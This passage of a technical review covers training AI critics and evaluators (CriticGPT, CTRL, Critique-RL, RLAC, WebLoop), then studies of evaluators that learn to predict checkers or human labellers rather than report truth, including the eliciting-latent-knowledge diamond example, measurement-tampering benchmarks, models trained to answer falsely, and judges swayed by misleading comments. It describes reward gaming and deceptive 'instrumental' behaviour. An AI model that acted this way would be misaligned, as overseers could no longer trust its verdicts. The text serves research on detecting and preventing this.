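In step 4, the contractor rates each criticism from 1 to 7 on whether it names the planted bug, whether it misses any serious problem, whether it includes a nitpick or a problem that doesn't exist, and whether it is concise. The last rating is for overall quality, which the reward model learns to predict.

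The planted bug is meant to help the rater, who would otherwise struggle to check an obscure claim or notice what a criticism left out. It doesn't set the reward directly. Raters agreed with each other much more often about whether a criticism named the known bug than about whether it was complete or contained nitpicks. Critics trained only on unaltered code did far worse, although McAleese and colleagues measured this with GPT-4 instead of human raters.

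On code with planted bugs, raters preferred the models' criticism to human contractors' more than 80% of the time, and CriticGPT caught substantially more of the bugs. The contractors reported a median of five years' experience with Python, spent about 50 minutes on each review and could run the code. McAleese and colleagues think the contractors did worse mainly because they wrote fewer comments, but also because they didn't know some of the libraries and some bugs were very hard to spot.

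The researchers also tested CriticGPT on natural bugs, using ChatGPT answers in which an earlier rater had pointed out a clear fault. Raters preferred CriticGPT's criticism to a contractor's 63% of the time, and to criticism from ChatGPT, which had no special training as a critic, equally often. The advantage over people was smaller than on planted bugs, perhaps partly because a person had already found all of these bugs.

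McAleese and colleagues report that training on planted bugs also taught CriticGPT to leave out many types of error that were rare among those bugs. In its basic form, CriticGPT could be less thorough on natural bugs than ChatGPT, which had received more training overall. But it was better at finding natural bugs and avoiding false claims than a version of ChatGPT with a similar amount of training.

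In another experiment, criticism from an early CriticGPT-style critic made no significant difference to how accurately contractors judged harder programs. The contractors saw two solutions to a programming contest problem and had 20 minutes to decide which one passed the tests, without running either. The researchers suspect that the comparison was uneven, because they sampled many solutions to find these pairs but gave the critic only one attempt at each.

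They also trained classifiers to detect tampered code. In the 10% of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong, critics still named the planted bug about 54% of the time. Training a model to give a verdict evidently doesn't bring out everything it can notice about the work.

McAleese and colleagues proposed training models to plant the bugs, which might produce flaws closer to a policy's own mistakes. Developers have since used errors planted by models to train evaluators that give verdicts, as Bruches and colleagues did for RM-RF. Several later critics are also trained with rewards from a checker instead of human ratings.

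### Missed flaws and invented ones

A critic that reports more problems is more likely to include the real one, but also some that don't exist. McAleese and colleagues found this throughout their project. Models invented problems and raised nitpicks much more often than contractors did, though CriticGPT did so less than ChatGPT. Contractors who edited CriticGPT's drafts did so at a rate between those of the models and contractors working alone. They often deleted its comments and less often added their own, and their critiques were about as complete as CriticGPT's, with fewer false claims.

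The researchers also built a search method, Force Sampling Beam Search, that lets a developer choose how many problems the critic reports. It works as follows:

1. The program makes the critic start by quoting a passage of the code, then samples four versions of the comment that follows.
2. The reward model scores the four, and the program keeps the best two.
3. The program makes the critic quote another passage and samples four continuations of each. It repeats this step until there have been four rounds, which gives 4 + 8 + 8 + 8 = 28 criticisms.
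4. From all 28, it picks the one with the highest value of *r* + λ*k*, where *r* is the reward model's score, *k* is the number of quoted passages, and λ is a number the developer sets.

Suppose one criticism has two comments and a score of 1.0, while another has five comments and a score of 0.7. Each comment adds λ to the score. When λ is 0.05, the totals are 1.10 and 0.95, so the shorter criticism ranks higher. When λ is 0.2, the totals are 1.4 and 1.7, so the longer one does. In the experiments, raising λ increased CriticGPT's average from two comments to five without retraining.

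McAleese and colleagues don't know which setting is best. They wanted to help raters produce better training data, so a proper test would collect data and train a new policy at each setting, which they considered too expensive. The best setting presumably also depends on who reads the criticism. An invented bug wastes a human reviewer's time, but it may lead a policy that is revising its code to break working code.

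### Rewarding criticism that leads to a fix

*Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trains a critic called CTRL. The critic reads a programming problem and a solution, then writes an analysis, suggestions and a verdict. A second model, the policy, uses this criticism to rewrite the solution. The critic's reward is 1 if the new version passes every unit test and 0 otherwise. The policy stays fixed during training. Both models start as the same 32B coding model, and the training set has 18,820 contest problems.

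Useful criticism is rare at first, so training has two stages. In the first, a model writes criticism using hints based on the test results, and the critic learns to write the same criticism without the hints. The second stage uses GRPO to favour criticism that led to passing revisions. The reward is noisy because it also depends on how well the policy follows the advice. This noise made training unstable with an older algorithm that trains a second model to estimate each criticism's value.

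The table gives results on CodeContests, a set of difficult contest problems. All figures are percentages of the problems. Critics without test results saw only the problem and the solution.

| Feedback to the policy | Solved | Wrong solutions fixed | Correct solutions broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.9 | – | – |
| Untrained critic | 8.4 | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| CTRL after the first stage | 8.4 | 3.5 | 3.0 |
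| CTRL after both stages | 11.8 | 4.7 | 0.9 |
| Untrained critic that saw test results | 11.8 | 3.9 | 0.0 |

The policy solved 7.9% of the problems before any criticism. After the critic's first stage of training, revising in response to its criticism broke 38% of those correct solutions (3.0 percentage points). Reinforcement learning cut that share to 11%. About two thirds of the second stage's improvement came from breaking fewer correct solutions, and the rest came from fixing more wrong ones. The finished critic helped the policy as much as an untrained critic that could see the test results.

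Repeating the cycle of criticism and revision five times raised the share of problems solved to 16.2%. Five rounds with the critic also raised the score of GPT-4o, a stronger policy, from 20.6% to 25.5%. The gains on other coding benchmarks were small. On LiveCodeBench, one round raised the original policy's score from 30.5% to 33.2%, while GPT-4o scored 33.4% with CTRL and 35.4% with the untrained critic.

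This reward does not measure whether the criticism is true. If a critic writes "start again with a different method" and the rewrite passes, the critic gets full credit without having found the fault. Programs revised with CTRL's advice were less similar to the originals than those revised with an untrained critic's advice (average similarity 0.31 versus 0.48). Xie and colleagues interpret this as willingness to recommend major changes when needed. But the hints used in the first stage suggested restarting whenever a solution failed completely, so the critic may partly have learned to recommend rewrites from them.

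Reinforcement learning also did little to improve the critic's verdicts. The critic's macro F1 score, which averages its performance on correct and incorrect solutions, rose from 61.2 to 68.6 in the first stage, when the hints revealed which solutions passed. Reinforcement learning, the second stage, raised it only to 69.1.

### Learning to judge before advising

Poor verdicts limit the advice too, because a critic has to know whether an answer needs changing. Xi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Critique-RL*, studied this problem in mathematics, where an answer key serves as the checker. They trained a small critic on GSM8K with three versions of the revision reward:

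- 1 if the revised answer is correct, and 0 otherwise
- the same reward minus 1 if the original answer was already correct
- 1 for turning a wrong answer into a right one, 0.2 for keeping a right answer right, and 0 otherwise

Rewarding correct revisions produced a critic that helped the policy keep more of its correct answers but correct few of its wrong ones. Results were similar with and without the subtraction, as expected, because subtracting the same amount from the reward for every criticism of an answer doesn't change which criticism earns the most. A larger reward for corrections produced a critic that led the policy to fix more wrong answers but also made it change more right answers to wrong ones. Under every version of the reward, the critic got better at judging one kind of answer, correct or incorrect, and worse at judging the other.

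The timid behaviour makes sense if most of the policy's answers are already right. On GSM8K's test set, the 3B policy answered 66% of questions correctly before any criticism. If the critic approved every answer and the policy then changed nothing, the critic would earn the reward 66% of the time without checking any of them.

Xi and colleagues therefore begin by training the critic to judge. The first stage rewards only correct verdicts. In the second, the reward is

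*R* = *r*_revision + 0.2 · *r*_verdict,

where *r*_revision is 1 if the revised answer is correct and *r*_verdict is 1 if the verdict is correct. A KL term also keeps the critic close to where the first stage left it.

With Critique-RL's critic, the 3B policy solved 48.6% of the problems in MATH. It solved 46.1% with a critic that Xi and colleagues trained by CTRL's method, and 36.9% with no critic. The accuracy of the two critics' verdicts differed much more, at 82.8% for Critique-RL and 69.3% for CTRL's method. Recognising a wrong answer is often not enough to help the policy correct it.

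Better judgement seems to have improved the advice as well. In another test, the researchers supplied the correct verdicts, so the critics only had to give useful feedback. The policy then solved 53.3% of the problems with Critique-RL and 50.2% with CTRL's method.

There is stronger evidence for rewarding verdicts at some point in training than for rewarding them in the first stage. The evaluator scored 47.6% on MATH when training skipped the first stage but kept the verdict reward in the second, and 47.3% when training kept the first stage but dropped the verdict reward and the KL term from the second. Both versions beat CTRL's method and came within about a percentage point of the full method.

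### Having a checker test the claim

A critic can also make a claim specific enough for a program to test. For `last_n`, it might suggest testing *n* = 0. *RLAC* (reinforcement learning with an adversarial critic) uses such claims to train a critic and a policy against each other. The policy produces some work, the critic names one likely error, and an outside validator checks it. If the error is real, the critic gets a reward of 1 and the policy gets 0; otherwise, the rewards are reversed.

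The method, which *RLAC* (2025) introduces, rests on a simple piece of mathematics. Let *R*(*s*, *a*, *c*) be 1 if answer *a* to task *s* meets requirement *c*, and 0 if it doesn't. An answer is fully correct only if *R* is 1 for every requirement, which means that the lowest value of *R* has to be 1. Checking all the requirements is expensive or impossible, since a program may have endless unusual inputs. The critic instead searches for one requirement that the answer fails. Training therefore aims for

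max over π, min over π_c, of the average of *R*(*s*, *a*, *c*),

where π is the policy and π_c is the critic. If the critic were perfect, one check would be as good as checking everything.

The researchers tried this on short biographies and code. For a biography, the critic gives the number of a sentence and the false claim it contains, in no more than eight words. The validator first checks that the sentence really makes that claim, so that the critic can't earn a reward by inventing one, and then checks the claim against Wikipedia. For code, the critic supplies only a test input. The validator runs the policy's program and a reference solution on this input, and counts an error if the outputs differ. A language model wrote the reference solutions, and the researchers kept those that did well on the dataset's existing tests. If a reference solution is wrong on an unusual input, the critic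 can earn a reward for reporting an error in a correct program.

Training with an adversarial critic took far fewer checks than the methods it was compared with, and the results were slightly better. In eight-sentence biographies by an 8B model, it raised the share of facts that Wikipedia supported from 65.3% to 88.9%, using 77,000 checks. A method that checked every fact during training reached 86.7% with 439,000 checks. On code, the adversarial critic raised the stronger starting model's average score over several benchmarks from 55.1 to 56.6, using 192,000 tests. Ordinary training on test results reached 55.9 with 7.86 million tests.

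The results also depend on a reliable validator. When the researchers replaced its decisions with random ones, training lowered the share of supported facts in a 4B model's biographies from 61.9% to 60.7%. They also tried freezing the critic. On code, the share of the frozen critic's proposed tests that exposed a real error fell from 42% to 34% over three rounds, while the share for a critic that kept learning stayed above 39%. The policy had probably learned to avoid the errors that the frozen critic looked for. Better code could also have lowered the share, but the policy trained with this critic ended up slightly worse.

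Meng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Loop, Not Just the Page*, combine claim testing with a reward for useful revisions. Their system, WebLoop, uses one model to write a web page, criticise it and revise it. The critic reads the page's source code and a list of requirements, such as "poll results stay hidden until the user votes". For each requirement that the task states explicitly, it decides whether the page meets it and suggests a repair if not. A program then opens the page in a real browser, clicks through it and records which requirements hold. The critic never sees these results, which serve only to mark its judgements:

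*D* = (share of broken requirements it flags) + (share of working requirements it accepts) − 1.

A perfect critic gets *D* = 1. A critic that flags everything gets 1 + 0 − 1 = 0, and so does one that accepts everything. Using *D* therefore removes the reward for accepting everything, a reward that probably led the critics in Critique-RL's first experiments to flag too few errors.

For the first 15 updates, *D* is the critic's only reward. After that, the reward is *H* + 0.2*D*, where *H* measures how much the criticism improves the page. The model revises the page three times using the same criticism, and *H* is the average score of the revisions minus the original page's score. Averaging makes the reward depend less on one lucky or unlucky revision.

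Meng and colleagues compared several versions of this reward with a 9B model. The table gives scores for the revised pages on two benchmarks of working web pages.

| Critic's reward | WebRise | WebGen-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Judgements only (*D*) | 40.5 | 33.2 |
| Improvement only (*H*) | 38.0 | 34.6 |
| Both from the start | 39.5 | 33.2 |
| Judgements first, then both | 41.5 | 38.9 |
| No critic, but trained to revise | 40.0 | 26.7 |

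The staged version did best on both benchmarks, as it did in Critique-RL. But on WebRise, which tests pages in the same way as the training tasks, a model trained to revise without criticism scored within 1.5 points of it. The versions whose critics were trained on improvement alone, or on both rewards from the start, scored lower there than the model with no critic. The critic helped mostly on WebGen-Bench, where the staged version scored 12.2 points higher than the model with no critic. WebGen-Bench has only 101 websites, so the smaller differences on it may be due to chance.

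The trained critic still raises false alarms. In one case it wrongly reported that users couldn't select messages, because a hidden checkbox wasn't being updated. Selection worked because a different part of the code controlled the marker that users see. The labels are imperfect too. On 300 sampled checks, the automatic browser test agreed with one human reviewer 88% of the time and with another 90% of the time, while the reviewers agreed with each other 92% of the time.

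Training a model to criticize work may also make it better at producing that work. WebLoop's first drafts scored 39.1 on WebRise, compared with 36.9 for a model trained only to write pages. *Critique-Coder* (2025) trained a 4B model on a mix of coding problems and critiques, with rewards for correct critiques. The model scored 59.0 on LiveCodeBench, 2.4 points more than the same model trained only on coding problems. Training on critiques alone did worse than training on coding problems alone.

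### One criticism under each reward

An invented example shows how the rewards differ. A program has ten requirements and fails to meet two of them. A person planted one of these faults, and the policy made the other. The critic reports both faults and three problems that don't exist.

Suppose the policy repairs both faults 80% of the time if the criticism names both, and never repairs a fault that the criticism leaves out. Each false report has a 20% chance of making the policy break something that worked. If the criticism is only an instruction to start again, the new program is correct 45% of the time. With the five reported problems, three of them false, the revision passes with probability 0.8 × 0.8³, or about 41%.

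The table compares this critic with four others. For the reward from *RLAC*, which allows only one claim, the critic is assumed to pick one of its reports at random.

| What the critic reports | Names the planted fault | Chance that the revision passes | Chance that the claim is true | WebLoop's *D* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five problems, two of them real | 1 | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.63 |
| Only the two real faults | 1 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
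| Only the planted fault | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| A problem with every requirement | 1 | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0 |
| "Start again" | 0 | 0.45 | 0 | −1 |

If the reward depends only on naming the planted fault, false reports carry no penalty, and the critic does best by listing as many possible faults as it can. OpenAI's raters discouraged this by giving critiques lower overall ratings when they noticed invented problems.

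The revision reward roughly halves the score of the critic with three false reports, but only because those reports led the policy to break things. False reports that did no damage would not lower the score. "Start again" identifies neither fault, yet it scores slightly higher than five reports that include both.

*RLAC* tests a single claim from the critic, which encourages the critic to report only the fault it rates most likely to be real. When the work has no faults, the critic earns a reward only if the validator makes a mistake, so it never learns when to approve.

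The five-problem critic scores higher on WebLoop's *D* than the cautious one that reports only the planted fault. Missing one of the two broken requirements lowers *D* by 1/2, while a false alarm about one of the eight working requirements lowers it by 1/8, so one missed fault lowers the score as much as four false alarms. If five requirements were broken and five worked, the two mistakes would lower it equally. The balance between them depends on how many faults the page has. A developer who wants a different balance, perhaps because a maintainer will stop reading after two false alarms, would have to weight the two parts of *D* separately.

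Rewards from a checker also do little to train a critic to mention faults that no program tests. If a patch duplicates code already in the project, pointing this out earns nothing from *D*, or from a revision reward if the tests already pass. A contractor can instead plant a duplicate function, and a rater who knows about it can easily check whether the criticism mentions it. Planting flaws costs much more per example than running a test, but it can provide known labels for some of the faults that matter most to maintainers.

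## What an evaluator may learn instead of good judgement

Even if every label is right, an evaluator can learn the wrong rule from them. Suppose a developer trains an evaluator to answer "does this patch resolve the issue?", using test results as labels, and an audit finds no errors in the labels. The evaluator could fit them by judging whether a patch resolves the issue or by predicting whether it passes the tests, because both rules give the same answer on every patch in the training data.

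The training loss depends only on the evaluator's outputs and the labels, so two rules that give the same outputs on the training questions have the same loss. Reinforcement learning also gives them the same reward. Adding more examples of the same kind doesn't change this. Which rule the evaluator learns depends on what the starting model already represents and which rule is easier to learn from there.

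An evaluator that reports quality and one that predicts the checker's result differ on questions without known answers. If a patch passes its tests but duplicates code already in the project, the first will object and the second will approve. An essay has no checker's result to predict, so the second evaluator might rely on features that accompanied passing work in training, such as a confident tone or a tidy layout.

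### Christiano's proposed experiment

Christiano (2021), in *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes*, asked whether a model that learns to answer honestly where people can check will also answer honestly where they can't. His example is a language model that has learned to predict both English and French text but has seen few translations. The trainers want it to answer questions in English about French sentences. They can check its answers about grammar and definitions with a textbook and a dictionary, but not its answers about tone. The model must have learned something about tone, because it uses tone to predict the next words. Once the model has trained on grammar and definitions, bilingual judges mark its answers about tone.

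Christiano expected this simple version to fail. He thought success more likely if the trainers also rewarded plausible answers about tone. Someone who reads no French can still see that defining one word doesn't settle whether the author is angry or sad. Such checks rule out answers of the wrong kind, but a model can pass them by telling the truth or by bluffing well. He called bluffing, or telling people what they want to hear, the "instrumental policy". He put the chance of a strong positive result at about 50%.

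In the comments on *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes*, a sceptic put the chance of a negative result above 80%. Christiano thought that few rules would survive the plausibility checks, because giving coherent answers under enough checks requires a real understanding of what the terms mean. The sceptic replied that answers can pass the checks at any level of accuracy, from completely honest to coherent but often inaccurate.

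For an evaluator, test results and answer keys correspond to grammar and definitions, and the maintainer's opinion corresponds to tone. Christiano wanted experiments with only three to five categories of question, because moving from checkable to uncheckable questions is a single large jump. On that view, a developer learns more by holding out one entire category than by adding a thousand more coding problems.

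### Reporting the truth or predicting a person

Later that year, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, worked through the problem using an imaginary vault that holds a diamond. One model, the predictor, works out what a camera will show after a sequence of actions. A second component, the reporter, reads the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions such as "is the diamond still there?" People label only situations simple enough for them to be sure of the answer. Two reporters fit those labels:

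- The direct translator converts what the predictor has worked out into an answer.
- The human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the video.

If a thief swaps the diamond for a perfect fake, the direct translator answers "no" and the human simulator answers "yes". The predictor had to represent the swap to predict the video, so the information was available to both.

Labelling mistakes favour a human simulator, an evaluator that predicts what the human labellers would say, because it reproduces their mistakes. The same problem arises when a checker supplies the labels. If the checker lacks a test and so mislabels 50 of 1,000 training patches, an evaluator that judges every patch correctly matches 950 labels, while one that predicts the checker's verdict can match all 1,000.

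Christiano and colleagues considered better labels as a solution. A person could plan the tampering and then label it, much as OpenAI's contractors planted bugs and described them. An observer would miss some of this tampering, so a reporter that imitates the observer would lose reward. But a reporter that imitates a careful person who checks every trick a human could think of would still get all these cases right, and would fail only on tampering that no human could understand.

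That remaining failure matters less for an evaluator of ordinary patches, because the developer wants to know what a maintainer would decide, and predicting a careful maintainer's decision is close to that. The more immediate danger is that the evaluator learns to predict a test suite's results or a hurried rater's verdict, and planted flaws help against that.

### Why good judgement might be the easier rule

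Pretraining gives a language model some concept of correctness before anyone trains it as an evaluator. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) looked for this concept without labels, by searching models' internal activity for a pattern that takes opposite values for a statement and its negation. When the researchers put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt, the accuracy of one model's answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of answers read from its internal activity went from 82.1% to 83.8%.

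The concept can also carry over to other subjects. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, on statements about which of two numbers is larger. The probe ranked a safe sequence of computer commands above a malicious one 87% of the time on a 70B model, but only 67% of the time on an 8B model. Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, built a varied set of models that lie and found that training on general examples of avoiding deception was among the best remedies they studied.

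But pretraining also supplies many other concepts, and correctness isn't always the most prominent. Canavan and colleagues also used political statements labelled for both factual accuracy and political leaning. Even with a prompt about accuracy, almost every method gave answers that matched the political labels better than the accuracy labels. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) shows a different limit, using an invented judge who prefers any poem that mentions the sun. A method that relies on the model's existing concepts predicted this judge's preferences no better than chance. Many of a maintainer's requirements are similarly local, such as sending every warning through one particular function, and a general concept of good code won't include them.

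A second argument is that good judgement may be simpler than predicting the labels. An evaluator trained on test results, answer keys and planted errors could use one rule for all of them, which is to report whether the work is right. To predict the labels, it would have to model each test suite, each answer key and the habits of whoever planted the errors. Christiano and colleagues make a similar case for the direct translator, which only has to look up what the predictor has worked out, while the human simulator needs a model of how people reason.

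Christiano and colleagues argue that as the predictor grows and its concepts move further from human ones, the translation becomes more complicated, while the model of human reasoning stays the same size. Beyond some point, a preference for simple rules would favour the human simulator. Rewarding reporters that use little computation has a similar problem, though they found this idea more promising because the direct translator can reuse the predictor's work. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describe a proposal to reward reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's internal state. A human simulator could earn this reward without translating, by using the internal state as a source of random numbers to choose among plausible answers.

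These counterexamples are deliberate worst cases. Each describes a possible model on which a method fails, whether or not such models are common. They give good reason not to treat simplicity as a guarantee, but they are weak evidence about what a present-day evaluator learns from a few thousand patches.

### Why superficial cues might be easier still

To judge whether `last_n` is correct, an evaluator has to trace what the code does when *n* is 0, but it can see the code's length, style and comments immediately. If long, well-commented code is correct more often in the training data, the evaluator can improve quickly by learning to favour such code, and it then has less to gain from learning to trace.

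Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) found in *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)* that an evaluator can score well on a new subject without having learned good judgement. A 30B reward model trained to judge answers to Python problems judged answers about US history with 84% accuracy. But reward models trained on general instructions often failed tests in which the answer that followed the instruction was not the one that most resembled ordinary helpful text. These models preferred a disobedient answer if the instruction mentioned a $100 reward for disobeying, and an accurate answer if the instruction asked for an inaccurate one.

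The reward models tended to prefer whichever answer was more probable as text according to the original language model. Their choices matched that rule on 70% of test examples and the correct answer on 66%. Larger models did better on new subjects, but on average no better on the test sets built to expose cues. The models are old, and the largest had 30 billion parameters, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current evaluators. But a high score on a distant subject still doesn't show that an evaluator is judging correctness, because it could be following a cue that also works there.

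Later judges also respond to cues. In *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025) gave judges correct and incorrect programs and added comments that did not change what the programs did. The table, calculated from the paper's accuracy figures, shows how often GPT-4o approved Python programs.

| Added comment | Correct programs approved | Incorrect programs approved |
|---|---|---|
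| None | 84.7% | 36.9% |
| "Correct code" | 92.2% | 49.0% |
| A claim that the author is a beginner | 79.6% | 29.0% |
| A wrong description of the task | 60.5% | 17.5% |

The comments changed the judge's leniency much more than its ability to tell correct programs from incorrect ones. Without a comment, it approved correct programs 48 percentage points more often than incorrect ones. With a "correct code" comment or a wrong description, the difference was still 43 points. Asking the judges to write test cases before deciding didn't remove the effect.

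*A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) also distinguishes a shift in leniency from a loss of ability, in judges of answers about images. When the image, question and answer stayed the same, an ordinary plausible explanation shifted verdicts about as much on average as a deliberate attempt to persuade.

Cues may matter more on subjective questions. *The Silent Judge* (2025) asked models to choose between two pieces of text and changed only the labels stating who wrote them. The table shows how often each judge chose the first piece.

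| Judge and material | First labelled human, second AI | First labelled AI, second human | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, factual answers | 45% | 41% | 4 points |
| GPT-4o, stories | 78% | 62% | 16 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, factual answers | 56% | 50% | 6 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, stories | 83% | 61% | 22 points |

An evaluator that barely reacts to authorship on factual questions may therefore react strongly to it on stories, perhaps because there is less to check in a story. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) also covers factual answers and creative writing, and it reports clear differences between models, so a developer has to test the particular evaluator they use.

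These code, image and story judges were all general models following a prompt, so the results show which cues a model responds to before it is trained as an evaluator. Training on known labels could weaken those responses if the cues don't predict the labels. For example, training on PyINE's misleading comments would teach an evaluator to check comments against the code. But this only works for cues that someone thought to vary in the training data.

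### Building a conflict set

A conflict set is a collection of test cases in which judging by a superficial cue gives a different verdict from judging by real quality. For `last_n`, the set could include the faulty version with a long comment explaining how carefully it handles unusual inputs, and the corrected version with no comment.

In an invented example, two evaluators, A and B, each judge about 95% of ordinary patches correctly. The developer suspects that long comments influence them and builds 200 conflict cases, half of them faulty patches with long comments and half correct patches with none. A judges 170 of them correctly (85%) and B judges 60 correctly (30%). Random error is about 5 percentage points either way for A and 6 for B, so chance can't explain the difference. B also scores below the 50% expected from guessing, which suggests that the comments are driving its verdicts.

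An ordinary test would hardly show this difference. If conflict cases make up 2% of the patches, A is right 94.8% of the time and B 93.7%. At 40%, A is right 91% of the time and B 69%. The share of conflict cases could rise that far if a policy trains on B's verdicts, since B would reward the policy for adding comments.

The developer should also run the same 200 patches with all comments removed. If B now gets 180 right, its errors have fallen from 140 to 20, so the comments caused most of the original errors. If it still gets only about 60 right, the cause is something else, such as wrong labels or a different cue. The set also needs both halves. An evaluator that approves everything scores 50% on the full set, but it would score 0% on a set of only faulty patches with long comments, and would seem to be relying on the comments.

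Length-matched pairs test how well the evaluator does when it can't use length as a cue. If it picks the better answer in 95% of ordinary pairs but only 70% of length-matched pairs, it was probably relying on length. Length-matched pairs may also be closer in quality, so the developer should check whether people find them harder too.

A developer can swap the order of two answers, or their authorship labels, and check whether the evaluator still prefers the same answer. Neither test requires knowing which answer is better, so the developer can run both on essays or designs without paying experts. But the tests detect only sensitivity to what was swapped, and an evaluator that always prefers the longer essay would pass both.

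### Using a deliberately wrong test

To test whether an evaluator follows the checker, the developer needs cases in which the checker is wrong. Conflict sets built around comments or length don't show this. Suppose `last_n` must return an empty list when *n* is 0, according to its description, but someone changes test 2 to require the whole list. The evaluator sees the description, the code and the altered tests, and answers two questions about each version.

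| Question | Faulty version | Corrected version |
|---|---|---|
| Does it pass the tests shown? | Yes | No |
| Does it do what the description asks? | No | Yes |

An evaluator that follows the tests will answer "yes" to both questions about the faulty version, while one that follows the description will answer "no" to the second. The first question is a control, because an evaluator that gets it wrong may have failed to trace the code, and its answer to the second question is then weak evidence of which rule it learned. The description has to be explicit, or the evaluator could reasonably treat the tests as evidence of what the developer wanted.

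In *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) built a larger version of this situation, using the same example of a diamond in a vault. Each example is a short Python program in which a "robber" may remove a diamond object from a list. Three print statements measure whether the diamond seems to be there by checking the list's shine, hardness and text description. In 5,000 trusted training examples, the measurements always match the truth. In 20,000 others they may be wrong, because the program can, for example, replace the diamond with an equally hard rock and overwrite the functions that report shine and text. The developer has the measurements for every example but doesn't know which have been faked.

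The task is to train a classifier that detects the diamond, but a classifier that predicts the measurements would fit the trusted examples equally well. Roger and colleagues scored each method by how often it rated a real diamond above a successful fake. Their techniques beat simple baselines on most of the four such datasets they tested, but did worse than the same model trained on the true answers. The model could evidently learn to tell real diamonds from fakes, but it didn't fully do so without labels for the faked cases.

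### Models trained to answer falsely

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) tested the two rules directly in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. They trained 96 models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make a systematic mistake when it contained "Bob". In the addition task, for instance, a model given Bob's name accepted a sum only if its first digit was one too high.

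The researchers then trained probes using only Alice's examples. The model's output matches the correct answer in those examples, so a probe could learn to detect either. The two differ in Bob's examples, where probes that read the middle layers of the network mostly continued to give the correct answer even though the model answered falsely. The best method recovered 89% of the gap in performance between untruthful and truthful contexts. When the researchers trained it only on Alice's easy questions and tested it on Bob's hard ones, it recovered 75%.

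Probes that read later layers sometimes followed the model's false output instead of the right answer. With the same labels, the rule a probe learned depended on which layer it read. The probe results offer some hope that training on checkable questions brings out an existing concept of correctness, but a probe can learn a much narrower range of rules than a fully trained evaluator. The researchers had also added Bob's mistakes to models that had already learned the relevant facts, which may have made the right answer unusually easy to detect.

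Canavan and colleagues' newer experiments are less encouraging. They gave models a correct and an incorrect solution to each school mathematics problem, and added a cue to one of them at random. When the cue was a character who agreed with the solution, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than ten percentage points. Extra punctuation lowered accuracy by less than five points for most methods, and a change of tense by less than two. The loss was probably larger on the problems where the cue was on the incorrect solution, because in the other half or so, following the cue led to the right answer. The methods were prompts and probes on models without further training, so a fine-tuned evaluator might do better or worse.

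The size of the loss depended on the cue, so a conflict set built around punctuation would have made these methods look almost sound. A developer should therefore test several unrelated cues and keep some of them out of training. If an evaluator trained to ignore long comments also ignores claims about the author, it has probably learned to judge the work itself. If those claims still sway it, the training has corrected its response to one cue but not its reliance on such cues.

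## Testing whether the skill carries over to subjective questions

A conflict set helps to show which rule an evaluator follows, but not whether training on proxy questions made it better at the target question. To measure that, a developer has to compare the evaluator's accuracy on target questions before and after training. Published results often lack part of this comparison. Some give a high score on unfamiliar material without the starting model's score, and others come from evaluators that had practised on similar material.

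Transfer can also mean several things. Suppose an evaluator has learned to predict whether short Python patches pass their tests. A developer might then ask it about:

- a harder question, such as whether a patch that changes thirty files passes its tests
- a new subject with definite answers, such as whether a solution to a physics problem is right
- a matter of taste, such as whether a patch is well designed, on which two good maintainers may disagree

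Testing an evaluator on matters of taste requires test labels from people. Testing it on harder questions or new subjects is much cheaper, because a checker can usually supply the labels.

### Designing the experiment

The comparison needs three evaluators built from the same model: one with no evaluator training, one trained only on proxy questions, and one trained on target questions that people have labelled. If the target question is whether a maintainer would accept a patch, the experiment could go as follows:

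1. Collect patches that pass their tests, and ask three maintainers independently whether they would merge each one. Leave out failing patches, because maintainers reject nearly all of them, and an evaluator could improve on those just by predicting test results better.
2. Set aside 1,000 patches on which all three maintainers agree as the test set. Use labelled patches from other projects to train the target-trained evaluator.
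3. Train the proxy-trained evaluator on questions with known labels, and choose its settings by its accuracy on other proxy questions. If the developer instead keeps the version that does best on the test set, its score there will be too high.
4. Put the target question directly to all three evaluators, with the same prompt and the same computing allowance.
5. Repeat the training with several random seeds, since two runs of one recipe can differ by a few points.

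Unanimous labels make the test reliable, but also easier than a maintainer's ordinary work. The developer should report results on the disputed patches separately.

An untrained model can score badly for reasons that have little to do with judgement, such as giving its verdict in the wrong format or changing it when two answers swap places. Almost any evaluator training reduces these errors, so two more evaluators help to show how much of the improvement comes from better judgement. One trains on the same proxy questions with shuffled labels, so it can learn the format but not which answers are right. The other trains to solve the proxy questions instead of judging answers to them, which shows how much of the improvement comes from general reasoning practice.

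### The share of the gain recovered

Let *B*, *P* and *T* be the accuracies of the base, proxy-trained and target-trained evaluators on the target questions. The share of the gain recovered is

(*P* − *B*) / (*T* − *B*).

Suppose *B* is 62%, *P* is 68% and *T* is 77%. Training on maintainers' labels gained 15 points and training on proxy questions gained 6, so the share is 6/15, or 40%. A share of zero means proxy training did not help, and a negative share means it did harm. The share can exceed 100% if the developer had only a few target labels, so anyone reporting it should also state how many labels the target-trained evaluator was trained on.

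The three evaluators judge the same patches, so the uncertainty in *P* − *B* depends on how often exactly one of the two evaluators being compared is right. If this happens on a fraction *d* of *N* questions, the standard error of the difference is about √(*d*/*N*). With *d* at 0.20 and 1,000 patches, this is 1.4 points. The true gain from proxy training could then plausibly be from about 3 to 9 points, and the share from about 20% to 60%, even if *T* − *B* were known exactly. The share means very little when *T* is close to *B*. If *T* were 63%, for example, a gain of half a point would give a share of 50%.

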